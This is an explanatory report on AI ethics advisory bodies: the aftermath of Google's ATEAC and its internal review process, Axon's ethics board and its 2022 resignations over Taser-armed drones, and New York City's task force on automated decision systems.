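| Affected communities | No organisation representing them | Pay communities to review products (Joy Buolamwini, Algorithmic Justice League) and give more power to marginalised employees (Anna Lauren Hoffmann, University of Washington) |
| Power | Advice only | Authority to refuse projects (Sam Gregory, Witness), or at least clear institutional powers (Evan Selinger, Rochester Institute of Technology) |
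| Standard | Google's own AI Principles | International human rights law (Gregory) |
| Frequency | Four meetings in a year | Advice quick enough to keep up with product development (Raicu) |

Google evidently had criteria for choosing members and could easily have published them, but doing so would probably not have saved the council. A stated preference for outspoken people might have explained why Google chose James, but the employees objected to her opinions and would have gone on objecting. Pao's proposal would also have been easy to carry out, and Bryson's account supports it. The members learned each other's names from an email, which Bryson put off following up because she was busy.

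Lin compared ATEAC to a law council with only one lawyer. Buolamwini wanted people who were experts on their own lives as well as people with traditional expertise, and Bryson thought the members should know as many different things as possible. On a council of eight, adding the specialists Lin wanted would leave fewer seats for the people Buolamwini wanted, so including everyone would require a larger council.

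Giving the council more power would have made the choice of members even more contentious. If ATEAC could have refused projects, James would have shared that power, and employees would have had a stronger reason to oppose her. Gregory dealt with this by excluding anyone with a record of discrimination. His rule would work if people agreed on what counts as such a record, but James and the letter's signatories plainly did not. The rule would also have narrowed the range of opinion Google said it wanted.

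Raicu's demand for faster advice is hard to combine with independence. She doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products, given how quickly companies develop AI. But Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University pointed out that members of such boards all have other jobs. Advisers who work with a company every week also start to resemble its staff. Jones preferred to strengthen a company's outside opponents. In a Vox article quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), Kelsey Piper suggested a compromise in which a better board would meet more often and publish specific recommendations, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why. DeepMind's health panel had done something close to this in its two reports.

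Some of those asked had no faith in any board. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer, couldn't imagine a panel's advice overriding market demand. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told people outside Google to call their political representatives about regulation and people inside it to organise.

Jake Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, said companies tend to confuse two meanings of ethics. One is the daily work of finding and reducing harm, for instance by testing a product for bias. The other is judging whether a product should exist, given whom it hurts. He thought companies were comfortable with the first and terrified of the second. Google nevertheless had an internal procedure for both, which predated ATEAC.

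### Internal reviews that came first

In December 2018, three months before it announced ATEAC, Google described three groups that reviewed projects, products and deals under the AI Principles, according to 9to5Google. A "responsible innovation team" of social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers and others handled daily work and made the first assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet gave technical and practical advice. A council of senior executives, the Advanced Technology Review Council, handled the most difficult cases. Google did not publicly name the groups' members or leaders. By then it had finished more than 100 reviews, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*.

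Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* explains how a review works:

1. Any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look through new research papers and product ideas.
2. The reviewers pick out the principles that apply and weigh the likely benefits and harms. They use earlier decisions as precedents, much as a court would, and consult internal experts on subjects such as privacy and security.
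3. They decide whether Google should go ahead. If the decision could affect several products, the executive council makes it, and the result can become a new precedent.
4. They recommend tests and changes, and "if necessary" consult outside advisers, such as human rights experts.

The reviewers consult outsiders only in the last step, after Google has decided whether to pursue the project. Outsiders can affect how it proceeds, but the reviewers choose whom to consult and when. The executive council can stop a project. The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* drew this comparison in its headline soon after ATEAC ended.

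At the launch of ATEAC, Walker gave two examples of decisions Google had made itself. It had declined to supply face recognition because people might misuse it, and had released a lip-reading system despite worries about surveillance because it thought the benefits were greater. Someone at Google could therefore block a product, which ATEAC could not, but outsiders could not see how often this happened or how good the reasons were.

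Google's executive council and its reviewers were already at work before ATEAC collapsed, so the collapse did not cause the company to move oversight inside. Google had presented ATEAC as a complement to these internal groups, and when it ended, they carried on without the planned outside layer. The reviewers' anonymity, which protects them from the kind of petition that James faced, also dates from before that petition.

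The embarrassment over ATEAC may at least have put Google off creating another public council. Two months after promising other ways of getting outside opinions, the company wrote in Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) that it regularly sought feedback from outside experts, policymakers and civil society. This kind of consultation has no fixed members who could attract objections or resign. But Google did not give ATEAC's failure as the reason for it, so only the timing suggests a connection.

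There is better evidence that a different dispute changed Google's internal procedures. Timnit Gebru, a well-known AI ethics researcher, left the company in December 2020 after a conflict over a research paper. Two months later, Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) describes this as an attempt to stabilise the teams. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) stated that after a prominent researcher left, the company had changed its review of research papers to make it more consistent and transparent. The reviewers were all still internal to Google.

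### Changing the rules the reviewers apply

The three internal groups were still running in 2021. In April 2024 Google broke up some of the teams around them. According to Google's *Building for our AI future*, it moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, the lab it had formed by merging DeepMind with another of its AI groups. Google said it did this to bring them closer to the people who build the models. Other responsibility teams joined the central Trust and Safety department.

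Internal reviewers can apply only the principles the company has adopted, and Google rewrote its principles in February 2025. The 2018 version had ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the Washington privacy campaign group EPIC, reports that the new version's vaguer language left room for both. ATEAC would have had no power to prevent this, but its members could have objected in public. By 2025 no outside body had the job of advising on the principles.

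In 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the US Department of War use its models for any lawful purpose, although more than 600 employees had asked it not to. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who resigned over the contract, said he had earlier proposed a review body and that Hassabis told him to send the idea to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they did nothing with it before Google signed. The employees who opposed the council in 2019 had more signatures and a demand that was easier to meet, since Google lost little by giving up a council that had never met.

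### Who approves a frontier model in 2026

Google's *Progress Report*, published in February 2026, states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Other reviews cover the products that Google builds with them. The report does not list the forum's members or voting rules.

Two more internal bodies have related tasks. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board of directors, advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety, but does not approve releases. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council watches for new risks, reviews ethics and safety assessments and puts safeguards in place, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

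Google's written safety rules are less clear about who makes the final decision. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before wide release. Google updated the framework in April 2026 and added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls this section thin and says it leaves open who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release, and what happens when internal teams disagree.

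Before releasing Gemini 3 in late 2025, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from companies including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. These outside evaluators tested a model that was nearing release, which ATEAC never had the chance to do. But Google decides when to involve them. Under its framework, Google may engage external parties "as needed", and it told the OECD in 2025 that outside evaluators could provide "an additional signal" about how close a model is to a dangerous threshold.

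None of these arrangements gives an outsider a vote on a release. The AGI Futures Council comes closest because it includes Alphabet directors, who need not be employees, but it can only make recommendations. The Alphabet board could still overrule management on its own authority.

The people who supply the forum with evidence have since moved further from the laboratory. In August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind from Hassabis, who now advises him and works with Pichai on wider questions about AGI, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The same month, Google told staff that it would transfer the laboratory's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to the global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September.

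Global affairs, which runs Google's lobbying and public policy, was Walker's department when he announced ATEAC. DeepMind's responsibility team tests models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that staff had told their managers the move would make them less independent and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in the laboratory, and Google turned them down. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams together would give them more influence over safety across its products. In 2024 it had moved such teams into the laboratory, also for the sake of safety.

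## Axon's ethics board and the 2022 resignations

Axon Enterprise, an Arizona company, makes the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and contracts a person's muscles with an electric current. About 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers, and Axon is also the country's largest producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outsiders, which advised the company for four years, whereas Google's ATEAC never met.

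The board broke up in June 2022, when nine of its twelve members resigned over a plan to put Taser-armed drones in schools. It left several public reports and a record of one vote that gives the reasons on both sides, so its work is easier to judge than that of most such bodies.

### How the board worked

The board advised Axon but did not approve its products. When Axon announced the board in April 2018, it promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update. Axon picked the first members, and they suggested others, whom the board ratified. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members with backgrounds in AI, computer science, privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy.

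About forty civil rights groups wrote to the board as it started work. They considered real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical whatever the safeguards, and wanted the board to review all of Axon's digital products. They also argued that the process would "have no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities, including former prisoners. Axon had invited people from the civil liberties and racial justice movements to join, but most had declined, some because of the confidentiality agreement. The board printed the letter in its first report and admitted that its membership was less diverse than it should be. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had signed the letter, and by 2022 its surveillance litigation director, Jennifer Lynch, was on the board.

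The confidentiality agreement covered products in development. Members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but had to keep quiet about any that Axon dropped. In return, they could ask Axon's engineers detailed questions, and they said the company never refused them information. DeepMind's health panel had more freedom to speak but less access.

Axon also gave the board six written commitments, called operating principles. The first was that the board would get a chance to discuss the pros and cons of any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks. Axon would also consult the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. Employees could take their own concerns to a designated board member. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, though some members declined the meeting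 fee or gave it to charity.

The first report describes early problems. Axon took its duty to disclose so seriously that its presentations filled much of the first two meetings and left little time for discussion. Members learned about one product shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it. Axon then began sending short videos and briefings in advance and scheduling meetings around its development timetable.

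Axon also asked the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that promotes democratic control of policing, to staff the board. The centre drafted agendas, ran discussions and prepared reports, and Axon gave it $20,000 towards its costs. Its director, Barry Friedman, was already a member of the board and later chaired it. The arrangement gave the centre a lot of influence over the agenda, but it meant that the board's daily work was done by people Axon did not employ.

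The board mainly advised other companies to involve outsiders before designing a product, while changes are still easy to make. It also recommended repeated rounds of questions and advice, because members need time to absorb what they learn.

### What Axon changed

The board spent more of its first year on face recognition than on any other technology. Members examined three uses on body cameras that they expected to be among the less controversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. All three proved more difficult than expected. Nobody knew how often drivers forget their licences, so the benefit was uncertain. The wanted list could easily grow, and most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences.

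The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and that it should not be used on them at least until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. In response, Axon agreed not to develop products that match faces to a database, "given the current state of the technology", according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on such a product, but police agencies wanted one, so Axon gave up potential sales.

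The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with two further changes. Axon withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media and set up a Community Advisory Coalition to hear from community leaders about its products. The statement gives no details of the social media tool, so it is hard to tell how much Axon gave up or how far the board was responsible.

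The board had weaker influence over automated licence plate readers, cameras that record passing cars and check them against police lists. Axon had already announced that it would enter this market when the board published its second report in October 2019. The board called for regulation of the whole industry, and its members later credited Axon with promoting such laws. The cameras were still a concern in September 2026, when Senator Hawley's office (2026) sent Axon a letter about them, citing a Florida woman who spent 13 days in jail after investigators relied on a search of a network run by another company, Flock.

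Axon had also rejected some of the board's advice before 2022, and the members had stayed. They knew that they were only advisers.

### The vote on a limited pilot

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the former members' account of what followed. The board studied the idea for more than a year. Some members thought certain uses, such as controlling protests or patrolling borders, did not deserve further discussion. The board therefore considered only the use it found most persuasive, which was using ION instead of a gun when an armed person made it dangerous for officers to come close. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that position often fire their guns.

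The board worked in two stages. It first designed a pilot with every safeguard it considered necessary:

- A human would decide on each shot, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first.
- Local legislators would have to authorise the pilot, and officers would have to be on the scene.
- Police would publish a report after each use, with video on a public website.
- Axon would vet its customers and be able to disable the weapon if they misused it.

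The board then voted in May 2022 on whether Axon should run the pilot with all of these safeguards in place. Eight members voted against and four in favour.

American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and the four supporters thought that a remote Taser could prevent many of these deaths. They also thought the safeguards made a trial in a few cities acceptable. Some of them considered the need for approval by elected legislators especially important. Smith later said that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the proposal.

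The eight opponents accepted that ION might save lives but doubted that police would follow the rules. Departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and officers who break them almost never pay damages themselves. The pilot was also designed for an ideal department, while the United States has about 18,000 departments of very uneven quality. Axon could vet a department but not every officer it might hire. In an average year, almost 1,100 police officers working in Florida had previously been fired by an agency. A successful pilot could also lead to sales to many departments that no one had vetted.

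Much of the disagreement was about whether officers would use the drone in place of a gun or in place of talking and waiting. At the board's request, Axon paid for a review of research on ordinary Tasers. Only three studies supported conclusions about cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, officers with Tasers used force 10% more often overall and did not fire their guns less, although the use of force fell after Axon changed its training. A British study found 23% more use of force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but the Tasers were not randomly assigned. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers did use Tasers in place of more serious force, but they were in no real danger.

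This evidence did little to strengthen the supporters' case, but it did not refute it, because none of the studies concerned drones. The problem with the opponents' case was that most of their objections were to the state of American policing, which Axon could not fix by improving the product. The company could follow their advice only by waiting for reforms that might take decades.

### From the announcement to the resignations

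On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-equipped drones to stop mass shootings. The announcement came less than three weeks after the vote, before the board had explained its reasons to the company.

The new plan was much wider than the pilot. Schools and other public places would install the drones in advance, perhaps in their ceilings. After a shooting began, a remote operator would fly the nearest drone using the building's cameras. Axon expected to have a working proof of concept the following year. The board had briefly mentioned school shootings in its discussions but had never evaluated this use or proposed safeguards for it. It had also warned Axon for years against constant, real-time surveillance, which the school plan depended on. Several members also thought the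 idea was impractical, because mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone cannot open a door. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors to let the drones through.

Axon told the board about the announcement shortly beforehand. Friedman told The Markup, in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, that he had "begged" Rick Smith, the company's founder and chief executive, to consult the board first, as the operating principles required. Under the same principles, Axon was to hold a discussion with the board whenever it was considering a risky new technology, and the members had no such discussion about schools. Axon could have replied that the consultation requirement applied before a product launch and that it was announcing a concept, but this would not have explained the missing discussion.

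On 6 June nine members resigned. They wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner", and many of them felt the company was exploiting the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo. Those who left included Friedman, Lynch, the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, and Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI and later an advocate of outside audits of AI companies. The Policing Project stopped staffing the board at the same time. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine must have supported it and could not have been objecting to Taser drones as such.

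Accounts differ on the size of the board. Friedman and colleagues count twelve members at the time, which fits the eight-to-four vote. A total of thirteen would have to include someone who did not vote, such as Axon's liaison to the board. Some accounts of the resignations give eleven, which matches the membership in 2019. The number who resigned is more certain because all nine signed the statement, although a 2025 Associated Press article gives the number as eight.

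Axon paused the project the same day. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith said he had made the announcement to "initiate a conversation on this as a potential solution". He had told a reporter the week before that he was "catastrophically disappointed" with the police in Uvalde, who waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He also regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

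Friedman replied that by Axon's own estimate the drone was at least a couple of years away, so no emergency justified skipping the board. He called the public dialogue a way of "jumping over the head of the board". Smith had a fair point that the public should have a say in whether schools install weapons, but he could have consulted the board for a few weeks and then held the same debate with its advice in hand. The idea was also not new to him, as his 2019 book *The End of Killing* describes an imaginary Taser drone that stops a shooting at a daycare centre.

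Smith also defended the board's lack of binding power. He argued that if the board governed the company, Axon would have to appoint more members with "pro-public safety views", which would defeat the purpose of having critical advisers. This is a serious argument, since a company has good reason to choose friendlier members if they can overrule it, but the nine who resigned had a different complaint. They had accepted that Axon might run the pilot against their advice, and had specified the controls it would need in that case. They resigned because Axon went ahead with something else without asking them.

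### What the resignations achieved for drones

Axon announced the project despite the members' vote and private pleas, but their resignations led the company to pause it four days later. When it announced the pause, Axon said it would "further engage with key constituencies", which left open a return to the plan. By January 2023, Smith was meeting teachers, policymakers and others to win more acceptance for armed drones.

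That month the nine former members and the Policing Project published their report on ION. Axon had agreed to a public report before the resignations, but the members could now write it without the company. The confidentiality agreement still bound them after they left, so they could discuss ION only because Axon had already made it public. Their report is a detailed guide for any other company or city that considers arming a drone. The Markup found in 2023 that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports and recommendations from its website.

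Axon remained interested in armed drones. In April 2023 it wrote that it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero had developed a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon give up Taser drones and criticised Smith for not seeking meaningful advice before his announcement. Axon answered that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but it did not share with The Markup how it calculated that estimate.

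In September 2023 Axon said its Taser drone was still in the early stages and not for sale. It had promised a proof of concept by about that time, so the resignations may have delayed the project. The engineering could also have been harder than Smith expected. Axon had said by then that interest was highest in uses by public safety agencies, which suggests weak demand from schools.

Axon's *2025 Responsibility Report* promises that the company's robots will never decide on their own to use force and says that Axon does not make intentionally lethal weapons. The ethics board had asked for both commitments. However, Axon had proposed similar principles for ION before the board drew up its safeguards, so the commitments are poor evidence of the board's influence. The report also lists the introduction of an AI ethics board under 2020, two years after it happened, and leaves the resignations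 out of the company's history.

Axon's drone business has since grown much larger. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that Axon announced a $1.2 billion deal with the drone maker Skydio in November 2026. Axon will be the only company selling Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. The two companies offer a system that sends a drone to an emergency ahead of officers, which Axon says has cut response times to priority calls by up to 65%. The deal would give Axon many of the customers that a Taser drone would need, though it is not a decision to arm Skydio's drones.

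### Face recognition returns

The board's best-known success lasted six years, until 2 December 2025, when Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He wrote that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019 and that rules for overseeing it were clearer.

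The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press article, describes the trial. About 50 officers wore the cameras in daylight until the end of December. The software compared faces with a list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise high-risk, and a list of 724 people with a serious criminal warrant. Officers did not see the matches on the street, because staff analysed them later at the station. The police hoped eventually to warn officers when a dangerous person was nearby.

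This was close to the "most wanted" list that the board had discussed in 2019, so the board's conditions from that time are a good test of the trial. Smith's rules meet some of them. The board had worried that a false match would prime officers for a hostile encounter with an innocent person, and Axon now sets its software to avoid false matches even if it misses some people on the list. A human must also review every match.

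The technology does not appear to meet the condition that it work equally well for everyone. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals". It also would not name the supplier of the face recognition software, so outsiders cannot easily check its claim of greater accuracy.

The board had wanted public debate before any community adopted face recognition. In Edmonton, the provincial privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy risk assessment on the day the trial was announced. The police said they did not need her approval for a trial, and she disagreed, according to CBC News as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. Friedman said that a pilot was "a great idea" but that this one lacked transparency and accountability.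 He wanted Axon to publish its own tests.

If the board had survived, Axon could still have run the trial, since the company was always free to reject the board's advice. But the members would probably have heard about the trial earlier and could have published their objections once Axon made it public. Instead, Friedman had to respond after the trial had started. One critic still cited the board's 2019 report against the Edmonton police, in an article quoted by Biometric Update.

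In October 2026 Axon announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announcement lists features such as scanning driving licences and translating speech, and does not mention face recognition.

### The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council

In September 2022, three months after the resignations, Axon announced a new body to replace both the board and the Community Advisory Coalition, which Axon had set up at the board's urging.

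| | AI Ethics Board, 2018–2022 | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 at the end, mostly specialists in law, technology, policing and civil liberties | 15 in 2024, eight in the US and seven in the UK, mostly community leaders, justice campaigners and academics |
| Leadership | Friedman as chair, with staff from the Policing Project | An Axon executive vice president, as The Markup reported in 2023 |
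| Scope | Mainly AI products under consideration or in development | A limited number of early-stage products each year |
| Written rules | Six public operating principles | None on its website in 2023 |
| Publications | The board's own reports | A report for 2023, then a joint report with Axon's staff |

The council's membership is closer to what the civil rights groups asked for in 2018. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists Devon Simmons and Jeff Taylor, who both campaigned for reform after time in prison, and Bertha Purnell, a retired nurse who lost a son to gun violence and has since died. The UK members include a specialist in police ethics and several people who work with young people at risk of violence. The council has fewer specialists in AI and surveillance law than the old board, so its members may be better able to judge how a product will affect a neighbourhood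 than to question an engineer about error rates.

The limit on the council's work is less restrictive than it sounds, since the old board also found that it could not review every product and chose to concentrate on a few. Whether Axon has to bring its riskiest ideas to the council, as it had promised to do with the board, matters more. In 2023 the company would not tell The Markup directly whether the council was advising on armed drones, and declined to make members available for interviews.

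The council's publications have become less distinct from the company's. The council had its own report for 2023, but Axon expanded the next one into a "Responsible Innovation Report" that also covers Axon's Community Impact Team. Regina Holloway, who works on that team, manages the council. Axon's staff page shows that she previously worked at the Policing Project, which staffed the old board, but there is no record of what she brought from there to the council's design. Axon has not explained which features of the council, if any, were a response to the resignations.

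The council's best-documented work concerns Draft One, software that drafts police reports from body camera audio. Axon (2025) credits members with extensive advice on its design and policy. The company says it chose the name to make clear that officers must finish the report themselves, and that it limited the software's default use in serious cases such as felonies. EFF investigated the product and found that readers often cannot tell which parts of a report the AI wrote, and that the product seems designed to avoid audits. EFF had a member on the old board and regularly criticises police technology, but it based these findings on police records and Axon's own manuals. The old board had urged Axon in 2019 to build products that leave a clear trail for auditors. Without seeing the council's advice on Draft One, outsiders cannot tell whether its members missed this problem or raised it and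 were overruled.

The council still existed in late 2026. In its October announcement of the Body 5, Axon (2026) described the council as independent and as a key part of responsible innovation. Smith had written that the Edmonton trial proceeded "with insights from" the council, but did not say what those insights were or whether any member had objected.

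## Government and United Nations bodies with short lives

Government advisory bodies can end more quietly than Google's and Axon's boards, which broke up over disputes about their members or the company's plans. New York City's task force on algorithms dissolved on the schedule set by the law that created it. A new US administration dismissed the Department of Homeland Security's AI board along with the department's other advisory committees, and the United Nations' advisory body on AI finished its work. Two other American bodies still exist, but one has lost its leaders and the other stopped meeting for months.

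### A disclosure bill becomes a task force

New York City's agencies use software to help predict crime, inspect buildings and place pupils in schools, according to StateScoop's *New York City releases algorithm task force report*. City law defines an automated decision system as any computerised algorithm that makes decisions or helps people make them. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, proposed that agencies publish the source code of these systems and let the public test them. He had been unable to answer constituents' questions about the systems' results. City officials objected that publication would create security risks and help people game the systems.

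*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) describes how the bill was narrowed in that autumn's negotiations. Four years later, a different law included part of what the negotiators had removed.

| Stage | What the city would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| Vacca's bill, August 2017 | Source code, with a way for the public to test the systems |
| A draft from that autumn | A list of all systems and their purposes, plus a plan for releasing technical information or the reasons for withholding it |
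| Local Law 49, January 2018 | Nothing, but a task force would make recommendations |
| Local Law 35, passed in 2021 | A yearly list of each agency's algorithmic tools |

The Council passed Local Law 49 by 47 votes to none, and the law took effect without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature. It gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects, including how people could get an explanation of a decision that affected them, how the city could tell whether a system harmed some groups more than others, and what the public should know about each system. Agencies did not have to follow the advice or disclose anything that would interfere with police operations, endanger public safety or reveal a company's secrets. The task force was to dissolve 60 days after submitting its report.

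The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers. The co-chairs and six of the members worked for the city. The other eleven, whom de Blasio announced in May 2018, came from universities, the technology industry and organisations such as the Transgender Law Center, because the law required experts on algorithmic fairness and people from charities representing those affected by the systems. This membership was closer to what critics of Google's ATEAC had wanted for that council. The members complained mainly about the city's limits on what they could see.

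### Eleven months without an example

The task force spent its first autumn and winter mostly on defining an automated decision system. The law's definition was so broad that it arguably covered a spreadsheet that adds up a column. Some members thought this breadth would distract the city from the systems that mattered. Others feared that a narrower definition would let harmful systems escape review, including Meredith Whittaker, who had co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, she argues that whether a system counts should depend on its purpose, so a spreadsheet could qualify. Her argument is reasonable, since a simple formula can determine who receives a benefit.

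The outside members of New York City's task force wanted to see which systems the city was using. Two of them complained to the City Council on 4 April 2019, almost eleven months after their appointment. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, wrote that the city had not identified "even a single system" despite numerous requests. The task force had been developing "ADS Cards", a form on which the people who build or run a system would describe it in detail. The city had the members abandon the cards at the start of the year, for reasons the two did not understand. The day before the hearing, the city suggested that it might provide two examples at an unspecified date.

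City officials gave privacy and security as their reasons. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that these concerns mattered but thought nobody could weigh them without basic facts about real systems. At the same hearing, the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, revealed that the city did not plan to compile a list of its systems for the members or the public.

Some members also argued that the broad definition made it hard to pick out examples. AI Now weakened this argument a week after the hearing by publishing its own list of systems in use in New York, drawn from press reports and public documents. Outsiders could evidently name some clear cases without agreeing on the borderline ones.

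The two members asked the Council to give the task force a legal right to information if the city continued to withhold it. The law still contained no such right when the task force reported that November. By then the city had agreed on a process for legal review, and the members had looked at four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. Although a law had created the task force, its access to information depended on the city's goodwill. Axon's ethics board also had no such right and relied on the company's goodwill, but its members said the company never refused them information.

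The task force was also slow to hear from the public. Its website went up in November 2018 without a full list of members, and it held its first public forum the following April. According to Richardson, public comments ended half an hour early without explanation, and the city never put details of that summer's community meetings on the website. The task force reported holding six community sessions across all five boroughs, and admitted that the groups it most wanted to reach often had more pressing problems.

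### The official report and the shadow report

De Blasio released the task force's report on 19 November 2019. Its main recommendation was a central office to guide agencies in using automated decision systems. The office would decide which systems deserved the most attention, publish information about them where the law allowed, and handle questions from the public. The task force also recommended a procedure for testing whether a system harmed protected groups more than others, and for responding if it did.

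The members had collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and one another, but they kept only those on which they could reach consensus, so much of the detail was lost. Members disagreed on whether the central office should have enforcement powers, so the report did not propose any. Some wanted agencies to report highly detailed facts about each system, including the reasons for using it, but the report instead gave examples of what agencies "may" have to report. Archiving old systems was one of the six subjects in the law, but the members left open basic questions such as which parts to keep and for how long.

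A city spokesperson told MuckRock that the report reflected "an overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations". The New York Civil Liberties Union complained in testimony to the Council (NYCLU, 2020) that the report gave New Yorkers "little information on the actual use" of the systems. Both descriptions are fair. The consensus was wide partly because the members had left out what they disagreed about, and they could not describe the systems because they had not seen them.

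On 4 December, critics published a shadow report, a formal review by campaign groups of an official process. Rashida Richardson of AI Now, who had also proposed remedies after ATEAC failed, edited it. She and her contributors wrote it before they could read the official report, so they assessed how the task force had worked and not what it concluded. Many of them had lobbied the task force, and Whittaker endorsed their account, so it presents one side of the dispute. But Stoyanovich and Barocas had made the same main complaint under their own names, and the official report confirms that the members reviewed only four examples.

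The shadow report recommends that members of any similar body have the authority to demand information about all existing systems, without special exemptions. The government should pay members who are not civil servants and set money aside for independent experts and for informing the public. People from affected communities should be full members, not just consulted occasionally. For the city, Richardson and her contributors wanted a permanent, independent body that could enforce the rules against agencies. The task force relied on city employees for its research and administration, whereas DeepMind's health panel had a budget for outside experts.

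### An officer and a list

When de Blasio released the report, he signed an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. The task force's influence on this decision is documented, because it had asked for a central office and the city described the officer as "continuing the important conversations that the Task Force initiated". But the mayor left out things the members thought the office needed, including a secure budget. S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, pointed out in *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) that the officer had no allotted funds and no guarantee of a full list of the city's systems.

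Eric Adams became mayor in 2022, and his administration cut the post that year and gave its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The administration published an AI action plan with 37 goals in 2023.

The Council then returned to the idea of a list. A week after the task force's report came out, Peter Koo, who had chaired the technology committee at the time of the April hearing, introduced a bill that eventually became New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022). The law requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. It covers much of what the negotiators had dropped in 2017 and the task force's members had failed to obtain. Two of its sponsors, Rosenthal and Kallos, had also sponsored the law that created the task force. The shared sponsors, the timing and the content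 make it likely that the dispute over access prompted the law.

City officials also produced a workable definition of an algorithmic tool, which the task force had not managed to do in 18 months. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *2021 algorithmic tools reporting* covers tools that rely on complex data analysis, support an agency's decisions and have a material effect on the public. It excludes word processors and basic calculators. The definition is easier to apply than the old one, but it would probably exclude the kind of simple spreadsheet that Whittaker wanted to cover.

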